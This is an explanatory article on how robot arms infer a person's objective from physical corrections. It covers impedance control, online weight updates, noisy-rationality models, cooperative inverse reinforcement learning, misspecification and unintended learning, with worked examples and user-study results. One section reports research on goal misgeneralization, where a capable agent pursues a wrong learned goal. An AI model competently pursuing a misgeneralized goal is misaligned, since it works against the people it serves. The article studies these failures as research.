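# Learning what a person wants while a robot is working, and how the robot can learn the wrong goal

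## How a robot can learn a goal while it works, and what a wrong goal is

Learning from corrections is a branch of robotics in which a robot uses a person's corrections as evidence of how that person wants a task done. A correction is any change a person makes to the robot's behaviour while it works, such as pushing its arm, taking over its controls or telling it to keep away from something. In a standard example, a robot arm carries a coffee mug from a cabinet to a table while a person sits nearby. The arm holds the mug high above the table. The person knows the mug would break if it fell from that height, so they push the arm down.

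When the person lets go, a conventional arm goes back up. It runs impedance control, a method that Hogan (1985), in *Impedance Control*, worked out for machines that have to touch things. An ordinary position controller governs only where an arm goes. An impedance controller also governs how the arm gives way when something moves it off course. In a common version the motors imitate a spring and a damper that connect the arm to its planned path:

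motor command = K × (planned position − actual position) + B × (planned speed − actual speed)

K is the stiffness of the imaginary spring and B is the damping. The further the person pushes the arm from its path, the harder it pushes back, and a low K makes the arm feel soft. This makes contact safer for the person. Hogan calls the yielding a "disturbance response", and the robot does treat the push as only a disturbance. Its planned path doesn't change, so someone who wants the mug low has to hold it there until the task is over.

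Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017) argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* that people usually push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong, so the push carries information about what the robot should be doing. Their arm yields in the same springy way, but during the push it also revises the rule that led it to choose the high path, plans a new path under the revised rule, and moves the anchor of the spring to the new path. The mug then stays low after the person lets go. Without this revision, the method is plain impedance control.

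### What the robot revises

A robot's objective, or reward function, scores possible trajectories (the robot's path over time), and the robot plans the one that scores highest. A feature is a measurable aspect of the trajectory, such as the mug's height above the table or its tilt. Each feature has a weight, a number that sets how much the feature counts and whether it raises or lowers the score. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) multiply each feature by its weight, add up the results, and subtract a penalty for the person's effort, since the robot should not rely on someone steering it.

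An example with invented numbers shows how a weight changes the arm's path. Suppose the arm has two features, closeness to the table and directness of the route, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The high path gets 0.2 for closeness and 0.9 for directness, and a low path gets 0.9 and 0.6. If closeness has weight 0 and directness has weight 1, the high path scores higher, 0.9 to 0.6. If the weight on closeness rises to 1, the low path scores higher, 1.5 to 1.1, even though the planner, the motors and the room haven't changed.

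Learning weights has an advantage over only changing the current path, because the robot can apply what it learned later in the task. As Losey and colleagues point out, an arm that people have corrected towards one table will also move closer to a second table later on. However, a mistaken weight will also affect the robot's later movements.

The robot does not know the person's weights. Its hypothesis space is the set of all objectives it can consider, which here means every combination of weights on the features its designers gave it. Its "belief", a technical term that does not imply a mind, is a probability distribution over that set. Many systems simplify this by keeping only the most probable combination of weights.

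### Working back from behaviour to objective

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for an objective that would explain observed behaviour, whereas planning starts from an objective and works out how to behave. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out the problem for behaviour that is already optimal and identified its main difficulty, which is that many objectives fit the same behaviour. For example, an objective with every weight at zero fits any behaviour, because it makes all behaviour equally good.

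People are also not optimal. They hesitate, misjudge distances and push at an angle. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both troubles by giving every possible path a probability that rises exponentially with its reward. Applied to a person's choices, this is the noisily rational model, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(behaviour) ∝ exp(β × reward)

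Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over everything the person could have done gives a probability. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, the person acts at random, and as β grows without limit, the person comes closer to always picking the best option.

Suppose a person can either push the mug down or leave it alone, and the low path is worth 1 to them and the high path 0. With β = 0, they push half the time. With β = 1, they push with probability e/(e + 1), about 73%, and with β = 5, they push more than 99% of the time.

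The robot can also use the model in reverse, to infer the person's objective from their pushes. Suppose it starts with two equally probable objectives. Either the person wants the mug low, with the scores above, or they want it high, with the scores swapped. If the robot's designers set β to 1, one downward push raises the probability of "low" from 50% to 73%, and a second, independent push raises it to 88%. If they set β to 5, a single push raises it past 99%. If they set β to zero, pushes don't change the probabilities at all. So β also determines how strongly each push affects the robot's estimate, and if it is set too high, the robot can become almost certain of an objective after someone stumbles against its elbow once.

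The same formula applies to more than pushing. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) used it to describe demonstrations, comparisons, spoken instructions and even the off switch, by asking in each case what else the person could have done. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it running. The robot can therefore compare the trajectory it was about to complete with one in which it stops immediately, and shift its belief towards objectives that favour stopping.

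### From whole demonstrations to a push in mid-task

Early work on learning goals used complete demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues took over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and inferred how the drivers weighed road types, speeds, lanes and turns. On trips held back for testing, the learned objective predicted routes that shared 79% of their distance with the drivers' actual routes on average, against 72% for a model that picked the fastest route.

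Demonstrating a task on a robot arm with seven joints is hard because the person has to supply the position of the whole arm, not just the hand, at every moment. *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) describes a robot that learns from corrections instead. The robot proposes a trajectory, such as one that carries a knife too close to a flower. The user either picks a better one from a ranked list or takes hold of the arm and moves a single point on the path. The user's choice only has to be somewhat better, on average, than the robot's proposal. The robot then adjusts its weights and proposes a new trajectory in the next round.

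They measured success by regret, which is how much worse the robot's behaviour is than the best behaviour under the person's true objective, averaged over all rounds. They proved that the upper limit on regret shrinks at the same rate as it would with perfect demonstrations. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) describes a later version that added on-screen editing and covered 35 household and 16 grocery-checkout tasks. Users needed only a few minutes to train the robot.

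In that arrangement, the correction improves the next attempt. In 2017, Bajcsy and colleagues had the robot learn during the task, so that a push changes the rest of the current motion. Shared-control systems, which combine a person's commands with the robot's own plan to determine the motion, had already inferred goals in real time, but only which position the person was heading for. Bajcsy and colleagues' robot also inferred how it should get there.

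The researchers tested it with ten people, all with technical backgrounds, who corrected an arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or passed it over a laptop. Compared with impedance control, the learning arm needed less force and less time in contact, and it came closer to the desired path. Participants rated how well it understood what they wanted at an average of 5.1 on a seven-point scale, against 1.7 for impedance control, but they did not find it any easier to predict. However, the researchers chose the objective, showed participants the desired path beforehand, and gave the robot the feature that each task depended on. The study is therefore good evidence that a push can convey a goal the robot can already represent, but it could not test what happens when the robot cannot represent the goal.

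### Wrong goals

A robot has learned a wrong goal when behaviour that scores well under its objective would score badly under the person's. For example, an arm has the wrong goal if it smoothly carries a full mug over an open laptop because the weights in its objective make the shortcut worthwhile. If it instead plans a low path but sags under the mug and clips a glass, it is pursuing the right goal and executing the plan badly.

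Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made this distinction for systems that learn by trial and error and then meet unfamiliar situations. One of their game-playing agents could still get through new levels but no longer pursued the coin it had learned to collect. They suggest that such failures might be more dangerous than incompetence, since a capable system can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the system must have been capable of achieving the intended goal; otherwise, the failure is one of capability.

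The distinction also applies to corrections, though neither paper is about them, and it is easier to apply when the weights are explicit. An engineer can compare the path the arm planned with the path it took. One kind of failure can also cause the other. If the arm sags and the person lifts it back to its planned height, a robot that treats every push as evidence about the objective will wrongly learn that the person prefers the mug higher.

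A robot can learn a wrong goal while it works for three main reasons: it treats an accidental part of the person's input as intentional, it has no feature that represents what the person wants, or it relies on a wrong model of how the person acts.

People often move a robot arm in ways they don't intend, because robot arms are awkward to push. Losey and colleagues describe a person who presses the mug towards the table and accidentally tilts it too. A robot that learns from everything that changed will adjust its weight for tilt as well as its weight for height, and may then carry a full mug at an angle. They use the term "unintended learning" for a change in the learned objective that the person did not mean to cause.

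A missing feature is harder for the robot to detect. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who wants cups kept near the table and a robot whose objective cannot refer to the table at all. This mismatch between the robot's assumptions and reality is called misspecification. Keeping a probability for every objective does not help, because the probabilities only rank the available objectives against one another, and all of them are wrong. Bobu and colleagues therefore have the robot estimate how well any of its objectives explains the person's input, a quantity they call situational confidence. Without such a check, a missing feature can make an accident worse. If a person pushes the robot to change height and accidentally changes the tilt too, a robot that can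 represent tilt but not height will learn only from the accidental tilt.

The robot's model of the person can be wrong even when the features are right and the input is clean. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, point out that a corrected path may be only an acceptable recovery from a bad position, not the behaviour the person would have chosen from the start. The robot can also misjudge what the person was able to do. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes they also saw the cheaper, larger packet infers that they like flashy wrapping and paying more. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, the median loss from such errors was zero for every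 type of mismatch. But in the worst cases, the person's choice looked like the worst option on the robot's list, and the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted. The same could happen when a person pushes a robot's arm, if they can reach it from only one side and the robot assumes they could have pushed it in any direction.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) mention someone who steers a robot arm badly because the controls are unfamiliar, which leads the robot to infer the wrong goal. They also prove that when a robot learns from demonstrations in a task with continuous actions, one can always construct a hypothetical person who differs arbitrarily little from the robot's model but whose inferred weights are badly wrong. This construction is contrived, because it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the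 actions the robot happened to record.

Their other, more encouraging result assumes, roughly, that raising the reward for an option never makes a person who already prefers it switch to something else. Under that condition, the expected squared error in the weights is at most a constant times the average error in the model of the person, so a more accurate model gives a tighter bound on the error in the weights. Their experiments in small grid worlds and a lunar-landing game were consistent with this, although they also found a simple navigation problem that breaks the condition. The guarantee also assumes that the true objective is in the hypothesis space, so it doesn't cover the person whose robot has no feature for the table.

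## Turning a push into a new objective

Even a robot with the right features must turn a force on its joints into a new set of weights while the arm is still moving. Bajcsy and colleagues do this with a loop that runs at every time step. The robot measures the push, estimates the path the person wants, compares that path with its own plan, changes the weights, plans again and follows the new plan gently enough that the person can push again.

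### One pass through the loop

The push reaches the robot as torques (turning forces) at its joints. A torque at one instant isn't a path, so the robot makes one by bending its plan in the direction of the push:

intended path = planned path + μ × A⁻¹ × push

Here the push is a list with one entry for each moment of the task, all zero except the current one. The number μ sets how far a given force bends the path, and the matrix A sets the shape of the bend. Suppose a path has five points with fixed ends, and a push moves the middle point down by 10 cm. If A measures only how far each point has moved, the other points stay where they were and the path has a spike. Losey and colleagues use a version of A that links each point to its neighbours, so the points on either side each move down by 5 cm.

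Losey and O'Malley (2017) introduced this way of bending a path in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, but used it without any learning. A push changed a stretch of the path ahead, and the robot rejoined its original path at the end of that stretch. In their experiments on a force-feedback device, people used less force and moved better with this method than with impedance control alone.

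Bajcsy and colleagues' robot goes further and uses the bent path as evidence. It adds up each feature along the intended path and along the planned path, and changes the weights in proportion to the difference:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of intended path − features of planned path)

The learning rate α is a positive number that sets the size of the change. A feature's weight goes up if the push increased that feature and down if the push reduced it.

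Suppose the arm carrying the mug has two features whose weights it must learn, closeness to the table and closeness to the person. Both weights start at 0, and α is 1. A preference for short routes has a fixed weight, so the arm plans to go straight to its goal. The planned path scores 0.30 for closeness to the table and 0.50 for closeness to the person. The person pushes the arm down, and the bent path scores 0.60 on both:

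new weights = (0, 0) + 1 × [(0.60, 0.60) − (0.30, 0.50)] = (0.30, 0.10)

The arm now favours paths near the table. It also weakly favours paths near the person, which may be an accident of how they pushed. Such side effects are common. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that dragging an arm away from a laptop also lengthens the arm's path and changes its posture.

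A trajectory optimiser then finds the best path under the new weights, from the start of the task to the goal. Planning only from the arm's current position would be quicker, but Losey and colleagues avoid this because the path would always pass through wherever the person had pushed the arm. The impedance controller's imaginary spring would then exert no force, and the person could not feel whether the robot still planned to go somewhere else. If the person keeps pushing, the loop repeats, starting from the new plan. Once they let go, the intended and planned paths are the same, so the weights stop changing.

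### How large the change should be

Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, worked out when an update brings the weights closer to the person's true ones. Write g for the difference in features and e for the error, meaning the true weights minus the current weights. The update reduces the error when

α × ‖g‖² < 2 × (e · g)

The left side contains the squared length of g, and the dot product on the right multiplies matching entries and adds them up. Suppose the person's true weights in the mug example are (0.5, 0). Then e is (0.5, 0) and g is (0.30, 0.10). This makes e · g 0.15 and ‖g‖² 0.10, so the update helps for any α below 3. With α at 1, the distance to the true weights falls from 0.50 to about 0.22. With α at 4, the weights become (1.2, 0.4) and the distance rises to about 0.81. If e · g is negative, the push points away from the person's objective, and no positive α will help.

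Pushing too hard has the same effect as setting α too high, because it makes g larger. Mehta and colleagues describe a person whose overcorrections make a robot arm alternate between avoiding a pitcher and approaching it. To address this, they train a neural network on simulated people before the task, so that it adjusts the update and more pushes satisfy the condition. In a study with 12 people, this gave lower regret and shorter correction times than two earlier rules that filter out parts of the person's input. But the training relies on the designers' guess about which objectives people are likely to have. When that guess was wrong in simulations of a robot arm, the method did no better than the earlier rules.

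### A decision problem with a hidden objective

Jain and colleagues had already used essentially the same update rule to improve a robot's next attempt. Bajcsy and colleagues derived it differently, by first defining the best possible response to a push and then simplifying it until a robot could compute it in time.

Their definition uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for choosing actions when something important is hidden. The robot can observe its joint positions and speeds but not the person's weights. At each step it applies torques, receives a reward that depends on the weights, and observes what the person does. A push is therefore an observation about the weights, and it also moves the arm.

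The robot interprets the push with the noisily rational model, using the push's Q-value as the reward. The Q-value is the total reward the robot would collect if the person added that push to the robot's own torque now and the robot behaved perfectly afterwards. Solving the whole problem would give the best torque for every belief about the weights. That torque might move the robot in a way that prompts the person to reveal what they want.

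Losey and colleagues note that the most general version of the problem is a game between the person and the robot. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined this game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the person's objective, but only the person knows that objective. In this game, a robot that sees someone reach for coffee every morning should learn to help them get it, rather than to want coffee itself.

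Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if one planner could choose both players' strategies in advance, the game would reduce to a POMDP with a single decision-maker. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible objectives, and the robot can act optimally using only the current state and its belief about the objective, without remembering the full history. But real people do not follow a planner's strategy, and the paper leaves open how a person and a robot would come to coordinate.

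The person has a reason to teach the robot, because both players gain when it understands the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person makes two items, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expected people to ignore it would conclude that staples are worth more and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, their items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person does better by choosing an action that is slightly worse in itself but more informative.

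Some evidence from simulations suggests that teaching helps a lot. In a cooking task in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a simulated person and a robot made the correct recipe 94% of the time when the person acted as a teacher and 70% of the time when the person acted as if alone. These figures are averages over four models that the robot could have of the person. When the person's choices were noisy, the figures fell to 91% and 41%.

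Bajcsy and colleagues model a person who pushes the robot towards what they want, with some noise, without considering what the robot will infer. This makes the problem easier, but real users may behave differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to adapt their demonstrations to the way a robot learns. For example, someone who has noticed that the arm responds weakly might exaggerate a push to teach it, and the robot would then learn too large a weight.

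### Making it fast enough

Even with the person's behaviour fixed, the problem is too hard to solve exactly during a push. Losey and colleagues mention a toy problem with four state dimensions that recent methods could not solve exactly within a second. An arm with seven joints has 14 dimensions for position and speed, plus one for every unknown weight. Losey and colleagues therefore make several approximations, each with a drawback.

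The robot chooses its actions as if it will learn the true weights at the next time step. This approximation, called QMDP, lets it separate acting from learning. It does the best it can under its current estimate and updates that estimate when someone pushes it. It also plans as if nobody will help, which the designers want because a robot should not count on someone to move its arm. However, the robot never moves just to learn more, for example to test whether the person cares about the table, because it plans as if it will soon know the answer anyway.

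**Keeping one set of weights.** The fast method keeps only the most probable combination of weights instead of a full belief, so it doesn't record how uncertain the robot should be. Losey and O'Malley (2018) write in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* that such a robot "falsely assumes that it completely understands the human's preferences". In their example, a person pushes the robot's arm away from a laptop near a table, and the robot learns to avoid both, even though the person may be happy for it to cross the table.

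They show that a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements, gives an update of almost the same form. A matrix replaces α, and the robot recalculates it after each push from its current uncertainty. The robot can then be confident about the laptop but unsure about the table. But it has to estimate how its best path would shift if each weight changed, and assume that the noise follows a bell curve.

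**Planning a path instead of a policy.** A policy specifies an action for every situation the robot might face. The fast method computes one path and has the impedance controller follow it. Losey and colleagues say that learning preferences about dynamics, such as the timing of a movement, would require either a different way of inferring the intended path or a return to policies. If a person pushes because the arm is moving too fast, the robot may therefore treat the push as a correction to where the arm should go.

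Calculating the Q-value of a push would mean solving the control problem again for every set of weights. The robot instead treats the push as a bent path and scores that path by its total reward, minus a penalty for how far it departs from the plan. This is much quicker, but the robot's conclusions depend partly on μ and A, which the designers chose. If the person wanted a small dip around one object and the formula spreads the push over half the path, the robot will measure features along stretches the person had no opinion about.

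**Comparing the intended path with only one alternative.** To convert a path's score into a probability, the robot would have to add up the scores of all the paths the person could have wanted. Losey and colleagues estimate this sum with Laplace's method, which approximates it using the area around the robot's own plan. What remains is the difference in reward between the intended path and the planned one. After a single push, the robot looks for the weights that maximise

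weights · (feature difference) − ‖weights − old weights‖² / (2α)

Doubling the weights doubles the difference in reward, so the second term is needed to stop the weights from growing without limit. That term comes from the robot's prior, the assumption it starts with about which weights are probable, and it keeps the estimate near its starting point. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule. For the mug, the expression is 0.30w₁ + 0.10w₂ − ½(w₁² + w₂²), which is largest at (0.30, 0.10). α is therefore the variance of the prior as well as the step size, and choosing a large α means assuming that the initial weights were a poor guess.

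This approximation loses some information. A person who lowers the mug until its closeness to the table is 0.60 could perhaps have lowered it to 0.90. Under the full model, stopping at 0.60 is evidence against a very large weight, but the fast rule uses only the fact that 0.60 is higher than 0.30.

Jain and colleagues' bound on average regret also gives the rule some theoretical support. One term in the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, and the other depends on how far the person's feedback falls short of a fixed fraction of the possible improvement. The second term may not shrink if the person's corrections are consistently biased. The bound is also less reassuring for a robot in the middle of a task, because it covers many rounds and the person may push only a few times before the mug reaches the table.

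Wang and Fitzgerald still use the rule's central comparison. They train their system to assign a higher value to a corrected path than to the robot's planned continuation, but they replace the weighted sum of features with a neural network, which can represent preferences that a weighted sum cannot.

### Simulations

Losey and colleagues tested how much the approximations worsen performance by simulating a robot that carries coffee across a two-dimensional world. The robot initially preferred a straight path, while the simulated person wanted the cup closer to the table. When this person behaved as the robot's model predicted, the normalised regret was 0.55 for the fuller solution and 0.62 for the fast one, about 13% higher. Losey and colleagues also simulated a person who guided the robot back to the desired path whenever it strayed too far. The fuller solution again did better, but both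 had much less regret than impedance control, and they call the difference between the two solutions negligible by comparison.

This is a reasonable test of the later approximations, but the fuller solution was itself a QMDP, which treats the objective as about to become known. The comparison therefore doesn't measure what a robot loses by never seeking information. The fuller solution also had only two possible weights, 0 and 1, because it takes too much computation with continuous weights and more dimensions. The gap between the approximations and the fuller solution might be larger on a real arm, where nobody can compute the fuller solution to check.

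Another simulation compared learning from a push with only deforming the path. The person wanted the robot to keep the coffee away from a laptop. Both robots bent their paths with the same formula, but one adopted the bent path as its new plan while the other used it to update its weights and then replanned. The learning robot followed the preferred path on its own after four corrections. The deforming robot needed more corrections and more effort from the person, because each push changed only part of the path and the robot did not represent the reason for the push. Updating the objective therefore gave a benefit beyond letting a push alter the plan.

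### The first study with people

Bajcsy and colleagues ran their study with ten people and a JACO2, a seven-joint arm made by Kinova. Each participant worked with both the learning arm and one under impedance control, and the researchers varied which came first. After a practice task, participants attempted each of the three cup tasks twice with each arm, for 15 seconds per attempt.

The researchers reported an analysis of variance, in which the F value compares the differences between conditions with the variation within them. A larger F means a clearer difference. The effect sizes in the table are partial eta squared, calculated from the reported F values. Partial eta squared is the share of variation that the type of arm accounts for, once the other factors are set aside.

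| Measure | Result with learning | F(1, 116) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force the person applied | Lower | 86.29 | 0.43 |
| Time spent in contact | Lower | 75.52 | 0.39 |
| Distance from the desired behaviour | Lower | 21.85 | 0.16 |

All three differences had p-values below 0.0001, which are probably too small. Ten people did three tasks twice with each of two arms, making 120 attempts, and the 116 in the analysis is the number one would expect if all 120 were independent. But each person contributed 12 attempts, so they weren't independent. The survey analysis used one comparison per person and also found large differences. On a seven-point scale where higher is better, participants rated the learning arm 5.10 for how little effort it took to correct, against 1.25 for impedance control, and 4.80 against 1.80 for how well it collaborated.

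One participant said that if they pushed hard enough, the arm would sometimes "fall into another mode" and then do the task correctly. This may explain why the learning arm was no easier to predict, since the person feels the push and sees the new path but can't see the change in weights that connects them. Participants also improved marginally on their second attempt with impedance control but not with learning, which the researchers think may mean that impedance control is easier to get used to.

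Telling participants which objective to teach made it possible to measure success, since a person's private weights can't be observed directly. But it also removed much of the difficulty, because participants did not have to work out what they wanted while the arm was moving. The robot always began with a wrong objective, so there was always something to correct. It also had only one unknown weight, so it could not attribute a push to the wrong feature. The study did not include a condition in which the robot deformed its path without learning, so the evidence that learning works better than deformation comes from simulation.

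### Pushes that only make sense together

As a further approximation, the derivation treats pushes as independent once the objective is known, so the robot can evaluate each push separately and add up the evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where this fails. Two robot arms are carrying a full bag of groceries towards a wet part of the table. The person wants the bag somewhere else and doesn't want the arms to squeeze or stretch it, but can only move one arm at a time. Pushing one arm in the right direction changes the bag's shape, so the person then pushes the other arm to restore it.

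Suppose the robot's features are progress towards the right place and how well the bag keeps its shape, both weights start at 0, and α is 1. If the first push changes the features by (+0.3, −0.2), the weight on the bag's shape falls to −0.2, and a robot that replans immediately will prefer paths that deform the bag. Even if the second push adds 0.2 back, the weight only returns to 0. The robot has then learned that the person doesn't care about the bag's shape, although they made the second push because they do.

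Li and colleagues' solution is to score the pushes as a sequence. For each candidate objective, the robot calculates

evidence = sum of the rewards of the paths after each push − γ × sum of the squared forces

with recent paths counting for more than earlier ones. The number γ sets how much the person's effort counts. The rewards of the intermediate paths matter because people usually won't crush the groceries just to save themselves a push. The effort matters because an objective is less plausible if it would have made some of the pushes unnecessary.

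The robot then compares this evidence with the highest value that any sequence of the same number of pushes could have achieved under that objective. The probability of the observed pushes falls exponentially as the gap between the two grows. This comparison avoids the mistake with the bag. Someone who wants the bag moved and kept in shape can't move it without deforming it a little, so the best possible sequence under that objective also includes a brief deformation, and the observed squeeze counts only slightly against the objective.

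Finding the best sequence of pushes is slow because the robot must search over when to push and how hard. Li and colleagues run this search before the task starts, trying random timings and optimising the forces for each. During the task, the robot only scores the pushes it has received and looks up the stored maximum. This works for a limited set of candidate objectives, whereas Bajcsy and colleagues' rule can move the weights to any value.

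Nine people tested the method on two real arms, with five sequences of corrections each. The robot had to identify the right objective from three candidates, and the researchers again told participants which one to convey. It succeeded 82% of the time when it considered the corrections as a sequence, 53% when it waited until the end and looked only at the final path, and 31% when it treated pushes as independent, about the same as guessing. When it treated pushes as independent, it could also become less accurate as the person gave more corrections, because it counted each push that temporarily deformed the bag as new evidence for the wrong objective.

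In a browser-based task with 15 people, learning from the sequence of corrections had little advantage over using the final path when people corrected only one simulated robot. With two robots that had to stay in formation, the final path was much less informative, because even the best possible corrections could not fix everything at once.

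## Telling intended changes from accidental ones

In Li and colleagues' grocery example, the person made a second push to undo the side effect of the first. But people don't always notice side effects, and a robot that learns from every push may act on one before the person notices it. In the mug example, the user only wanted the mug lower, so the true weights were (0.5, 0), but one push left the robot with weights of (0.30, 0.10) and a slight preference for bringing the mug towards the user.

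### Why one push changes several features

A mug's position and orientation take six numbers to describe, three for each. Someone who wants to change only the mug's height has to keep the other five steady while up to seven of the robot's joints move. Pressing on the robot's forearm turns its shoulder and elbow, and the mug tilts unless the wrist turns back by a matching amount. People may also pull in whatever direction is comfortable, which could be towards their own body if they are sitting at a table.

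Even a perfectly controlled push can change several features, because the features overlap. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated two-lane road where avoiding a traffic cone means driving into a puddle. A car that learned only from its driver's steering would learn to avoid cones and favour puddles.

Collecting more pushes solves only part of the problem. If the mug tilts one way in one push and the other way in the next, the errors tend to cancel out. But every swerve around the cone leads into the puddle, so that error remains, as does the error from a habit of pulling the arm towards oneself. The feature differences don't reveal which changes were intended either, since someone who wanted the mug both lower and nearer could have produced the same (0.30, 0.10).

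### Updating one feature at a time

Losey and colleagues assume that a person is trying to change only one feature at any given moment. The robot then has to work out which one. For each weight, it calculates how the features of its best path would change if that weight rose slightly. Call the result Jᵢ, a list with one entry per feature. A push aimed at weight i should change the features in roughly the same proportions, so the model is

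P(feature difference | the person means feature i) ∝ exp(|Jᵢ · feature difference|)

The robot picks the feature with the highest probability. Calculating Jᵢ takes too long during a push, so Losey and colleagues assume that raising a weight mainly changes its own feature. The robot then only has to find the feature that changed most, update its weight as before and leave the other weights alone. For the mug, the feature difference (0.30, 0.10) becomes (0.30, 0), and the new weights are also (0.30, 0).

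The rule compares changes in different quantities, such as height and tilt, so its result depends on how the designers scale them. Losey and colleagues scale all features to have the same sensitivity.

The shortcut can also pick the wrong feature when features overlap. If the person sits right beside the lowest part of the route, a stronger preference for low paths would raise closeness to the table by 0.3 and closeness to the person by 0.4. A stronger preference for being near the person would raise only closeness to the person, by 0.5. Now suppose a push raises closeness to the table by 0.15 and closeness to the person by 0.20, exactly half the changes that a stronger preference for low paths would produce. The full model gives 0.125 for the table and 0.10 for the person, so it picks the table. The shortcut picks the person, because 0.20 is more than 0.15.

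Losey and colleagues first tried the rule on a simulated person who wanted coffee nearer the table and didn't care how near it came to them. When this person corrected the robot perfectly, updating one weight or all of them made no difference. The researchers then added noise to the corrections that tended to pull the robot towards the person's body. The person now had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight and 3.56 when it updated only one. The robot that updated every weight learned early on to stay near the person, who then had to undo this.

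Twelve people, eleven of them with technical backgrounds, then tested both rules on a real JACO2 arm. The robot's features were the length of its path, its distance from the table and the angle of the cup. In one task the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Each person did both tasks with both rules. The table compares the robot that updated one weight with the robot that updated every weight.

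| Measure | Only the height was wrong | Height and angle were both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | No clear difference | Better |
| Cup angle on the final learned path | Better | Better |
| Height on the final learned path | Worse | Better |
| Weight changes in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |

With the rule, people accidentally taught the robot the wrong thing less often, as its designers intended. In the survey, they rated the one-weight robot as better at learning what they meant and said they had less to undo. But they did not feel they had taught it more successfully, and the rule had no significant effect on how long or how hard they pushed. The saving in effort seen in the simulation therefore didn't clearly appear with real people.

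Losey and colleagues were surprised by the worse result for height and did not establish its cause. One possible explanation is that the one-weight robot learned nothing about height whenever a push tilted the cup more than lowered it, while the other robot still learned a little.

The researchers also told participants which rule the robot was using and how it interpreted their pushes. They did not tell anyone to correct one thing at a time, but people who understood the rule may have done so anyway. A new robot owner might not correct things separately, and might also face more than three features, some of them harder to understand than height and tilt.

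The one-feature assumption fails when the accidental change is larger than the intended one. A person who wants the mug slightly lower but tilts it badly will teach the robot only about tilt. The assumption can also fail late in a long push. If the person keeps holding the arm after the robot has learned to stay low and planned a new path, this might change closeness to the table by only 0.05, while the sideways pull still changes closeness to the person by 0.10. The robot chooses a feature again at every time step, so it would then learn from the sideways pull.

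### Tracking how certain each weight is

Instead of deciding which part of a push to ignore, a robot can learn from all of it and record how well the evidence supports each weight. Losey and O'Malley do this with their Kalman filter, which treats the features of the corrected path as a noisy measurement:

features of corrected path = features of best path under the true weights + noise

The filter also needs the Jᵢ values that the one-feature rule avoids calculating. If each weight affects only its own feature, and H is that feature's sensitivity to its weight, the filter is

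gain = variance × H / (variance × H² + noise variance)

new weight = old weight + gain × feature difference

new variance = (1 − gain × H) × variance

The variance measures how uncertain the robot is about the weight. The full method also adds a little variance between corrections, because people may not know exactly what they want and their preferences can drift.

Suppose both of the mug's weights start at 0 with a variance of 1, and the noise variance is 0.05. The table feature has a sensitivity of 0.5, because changing its weight moves the path a lot. The person feature has a sensitivity of only 0.1. The gain happens to be about 1.67 for both, so the new weights are (0.50, 0.17). The variance of the table weight falls to 0.17, but that of the person weight falls only to 0.83. The small change in closeness to the person could easily be noise, so the robot has learned little about that weight.

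The filter still leaves an accidental change in the second weight, which should be 0. Its estimate of 0.17 is further off than the 0.10 from the ordinary update, but the filter also gives a reason not to rely on that weight. Losey and O'Malley's cautious planner considers the estimated weights along with versions in which they are one standard deviation higher or lower, and picks the path with the highest worst-case score. For example, suppose two equally low paths both score 0.6 for closeness to the table, but one scores 0.6 for closeness to the person and the other scores 0.4. With the estimated weights, the path nearer the person scores 0.40 in total and the other scores 0.37. If the weight on the person is one standard deviation lower, the totals are −0.15 and 0.00, so the cautious planner would choose the path further from the person, while an ordinary planner would choose the nearer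 one.

In simulations with 48 layouts of a laptop, a table and a starting position, a robot with the filter estimated the weights more accurately and had less regret than one using the ordinary update. The simulated person corrected only the point on the path that was furthest from where they wanted it. This bias violated the filter's assumption about noise, so the result suggests the method can tolerate some bias. But Losey and O'Malley did not test it with real people, and their robot learned between repetitions of a task, not during one.

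A consistent bias could still mislead the robot, because the filter's uncertainty does not depend on whether the corrections agree. Losey and O'Malley point out that the robot can calculate its next uncertainty before it receives the correction, which helps it choose informative situations to practise in. But this means that ten contradictory pushes can leave the robot about as certain as ten consistent ones. If someone pulls the mug towards themselves every time, the robot will become steadily more certain that they want it there.

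### Training the update on sloppy teachers

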